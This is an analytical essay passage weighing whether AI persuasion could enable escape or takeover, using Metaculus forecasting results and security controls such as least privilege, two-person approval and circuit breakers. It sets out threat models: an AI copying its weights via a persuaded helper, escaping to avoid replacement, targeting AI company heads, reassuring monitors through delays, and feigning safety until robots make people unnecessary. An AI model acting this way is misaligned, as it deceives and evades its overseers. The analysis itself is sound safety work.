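Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", used the idea of a low ceiling to make testable predictions. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argued that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that no amount of skill can prevent because the events are partly random. They think humans are already close to the limit at forecasting and persuasion. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

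The condition about self-interest is important. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that earlier tests asked people only for an opinion, or to give a small sum such as a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway. AI systems have since beaten professional canvassers at raising donations, but the donors gave pence out of a £1 bonus. Nobody has run such a contest with a request that would seriously harm the person who agreed to it, and an ethics committee probably wouldn't allow one. The prediction about persuasion has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

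It would also be hard to settle, because people could argue about what counts as "meaningfully". Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much allowance to make for humans' limited patience. A large allowance would exclude much of what makes AI persuasive, since AI can keep talking indefinitely.

Forecasting is easier to score. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals in each round, where 0 would be a tie.

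| Period | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is so small that, if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce one at least that large about 94% of the time. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

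Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. A bot built on one of Anthropic's models came only 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, although another company's bot came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He did so in August, when a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, AFP reported.

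The prediction about forecasting is therefore weakened but not yet refuted. AI has won an open contest and drawn with a team of professionals. If the best humans are already near the limit, bots should catch up with them and then stop improving, because nobody can forecast what is random. The results so far fit this about as well as they fit continued improvement. If bots clearly outperform the best humans over the next few seasons, that will show that humans were not near the limit.

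That would weaken the case for a ceiling on persuasion, because Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same reason for both predictions. But it wouldn't destroy the case, because people resist being talked into harming themselves, and election forecasters face no such resistance.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a position that could hold even if both predictions fail. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They want institutions to reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. On this view, a very capable persuader could still face obstacles to achieving its goal, starting with reaching the right person.

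### Reaching the right person

According to MIRI, an AI needs only an internet connection to reach people. With one, it can open an email account, write to subordinates, phone people, hire freelancers and rent more computers. Chatbots don't have to look for an audience, since people come to them.

But being able to talk to people does not guarantee their attention. The chatbot that tried for weeks to change its users' views on basic income rarely found an occasion to mention the subject. The people who matter most to a plan, such as those who control a laboratory's computers, may also be few, busy and used to strange requests.

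An organisation can also limit whom an AI can contact. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the security principle of "least privilege", giving each person or program only the access its job requires. An AI that summarises medical records doesn't need an email account. The restriction takes little away from an AI's usefulness when its job is narrow, but companies want assistants that can do almost anything, and those need access to almost everything the company has.

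Authentication, meaning proof of who is asking, is a further obstacle. An AI that poses as the finance director will fail a call-back check. But authentication proves only identity. If the director really has an AI assistant that requests a payment, a clerk who checks will confirm that the request came from the assistant. The clerk still won't know whether the director wanted the payment, or what the assistant told the director to get it approved. An AI that already has a job in the company therefore doesn't need a pretext to pass this check.

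### A hundred tries at 1%

Even a poor persuader will probably succeed eventually if it can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The attempts may not be independent, though. Suppose that one organisation in ten has careless staff, each of whom would fall for the trick 10% of the time, and that staff at the other nine never would. The average chance per attempt is still 1%. But an AI that picks one organisation at random and makes all 100 attempts there has only about a 10% chance of success, because it will almost certainly succeed if the staff are careless but can't otherwise. An AI that tries one person in each of 100 organisations again has a 63% chance.

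If the AI improves with practice, so that its chance of success rises steadily from 1% on the first attempt to 2% on the hundredth, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 78% rather than 63%.

A failed attempt can also lead to a report that ends the attack. The table shows the chance of success within 100 attempts if each failure carries this risk.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Chance of at least one success |
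|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

The chance that a failed attempt is reported depends greatly on where the AI is. A laboratory that records and reviews everything a confined AI writes might catch most failed attempts. An AI that writes to strangers from throwaway accounts might face almost no risk, because most people delete suspicious messages without reporting them.

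Some people argue that if an AI has a 1% chance of talking someone into switching off the safeguards, the system can never be more than 99% secure, however good the safeguards are. This is true if one person can switch everything off. If two people must agree independently, and each has a 1% chance of giving in, the chance per attempt is 0.01%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%.

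Another reply is that developers might build an AI that doesn't gamble, just as a prisoner who faces a terrible punishment for a failed escape won't try one with a 1% chance of working. But prisoners have attempted escapes with very poor odds when staying seemed worse, and an AI that expected its developers to replace it might also have little to lose by trying to escape.

One success is enough only for some plans. A single stolen password may let an attacker into a company, but a plan that needs five people to agree, each with an independent 50% chance, succeeds only about 3% of the time. Matt and Sweat's escape plan relied on both tools and a car, and although Joyce Mitchell gave them the tools, the car never came.

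### Undoing the damage

Persuaded people often change their minds later, but they can't always undo what they did. Someone who copies an AI's weights to an outside computer may be unable to reverse it, because each copy can make others. So the AI would need its helper's cooperation for only a few minutes.

Organisations can make many other actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor list techniques that engineers already use, such as fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Stock markets added circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. A bank that held every large transfer for a day would similarly give a deceived employee time to ring head office.

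These methods don't depend on anyone being hard to persuade, so they are particularly useful against a persuader of unknown skill. However, they work only if somebody notices the problem during the delay, and a persuader who can also reassure the people monitoring it may prevent that until the delay ends. Delays also cost money, so businesses will be tempted to shorten them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that having a human approve every action would remove much of the benefit of automation, so either the human would end up approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor would win. Suppose an AI assistant makes 200 recommendations a day and its manager spends 30 seconds on each. Reviewing them takes 100 minutes a day, and after several months without a mistake the manager will probably stop reading them.

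### A slight advantage in a trusted position

Some people argue that an AI with enough scale, patience and trust would need only a slight edge over the best human persuaders to gain power. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for a crisis. It might not have to wait long, since AI could itself cause one by putting many people out of work.

On this view, the heads of AI companies are the obvious first targets. They already expect good things from AI and are probably biased in favour of systems they helped to create. A company whose models write software for much of the world could hide spyware in that software, so persuading its head might be worth more than persuading a million voters.

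An AI might also act as a go-between. A few talented people with different skills may not know or trust one another, but if they all trust the same AI, it can get them to work together. To do this, the AI would only have to be likeable and always available, not brilliant. Supporters of the argument also point to people who have wrecked their lives after becoming attached to a chatbot. But these people are more likely than average to be mentally ill, and leading someone to ruin is a different task from getting skilled help from them.

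In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, also argues that people become powerful by having the authority and trust to make others cooperate, not by out-scheming everyone. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone.

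If he is right, an AI could become powerful with little argument, by doing useful work until people depended on it. The danger would then come mostly from what its owners let it control, as El Chapo's power came from his money. One reader replied to Patel that thousands of copies of an AI with the same goals could cooperate, so they would need less trust from humans than a politician does.

Critics doubt that a slight advantage would last, because other people who want power will have AI systems too. If one AI wins over an extra million people, a rival with equal skill and access may cancel out that gain by arguing the opposite. Barak and Edelman say that an AI should be compared with humans who have AI help. They expect that a firm run entirely by AI would have little advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, because the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate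 long-term plans to pay off.

The examples of successful dictators are also misleading, because most people with the same ambitions fail. An AI could improve its chances by backing many of them, but any of them might expose it. Suppose that one would-be dictator in 10,000 succeeds, and that an AI's help doubles those odds. If the AI backs 100 of them, the chance that at least one takes over a country is still only about 2%. If each of the 100 also has a 5% chance of exposing the AI's involvement, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%.

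An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and make its chips would have to keep them willing to work. One sceptic asked how its position would differ from that of a chief executive who has persuaded the staff to share a set of values. The reply was that the AI would convince everyone it was safe, encourage them to build robots that could replace human workers, and take over when it no longer needed anyone. Under this plan, the AI would have to keep people convinced until the robots were built, while rival companies, governments and other AI systems had good reason to look for signs that it was lying.
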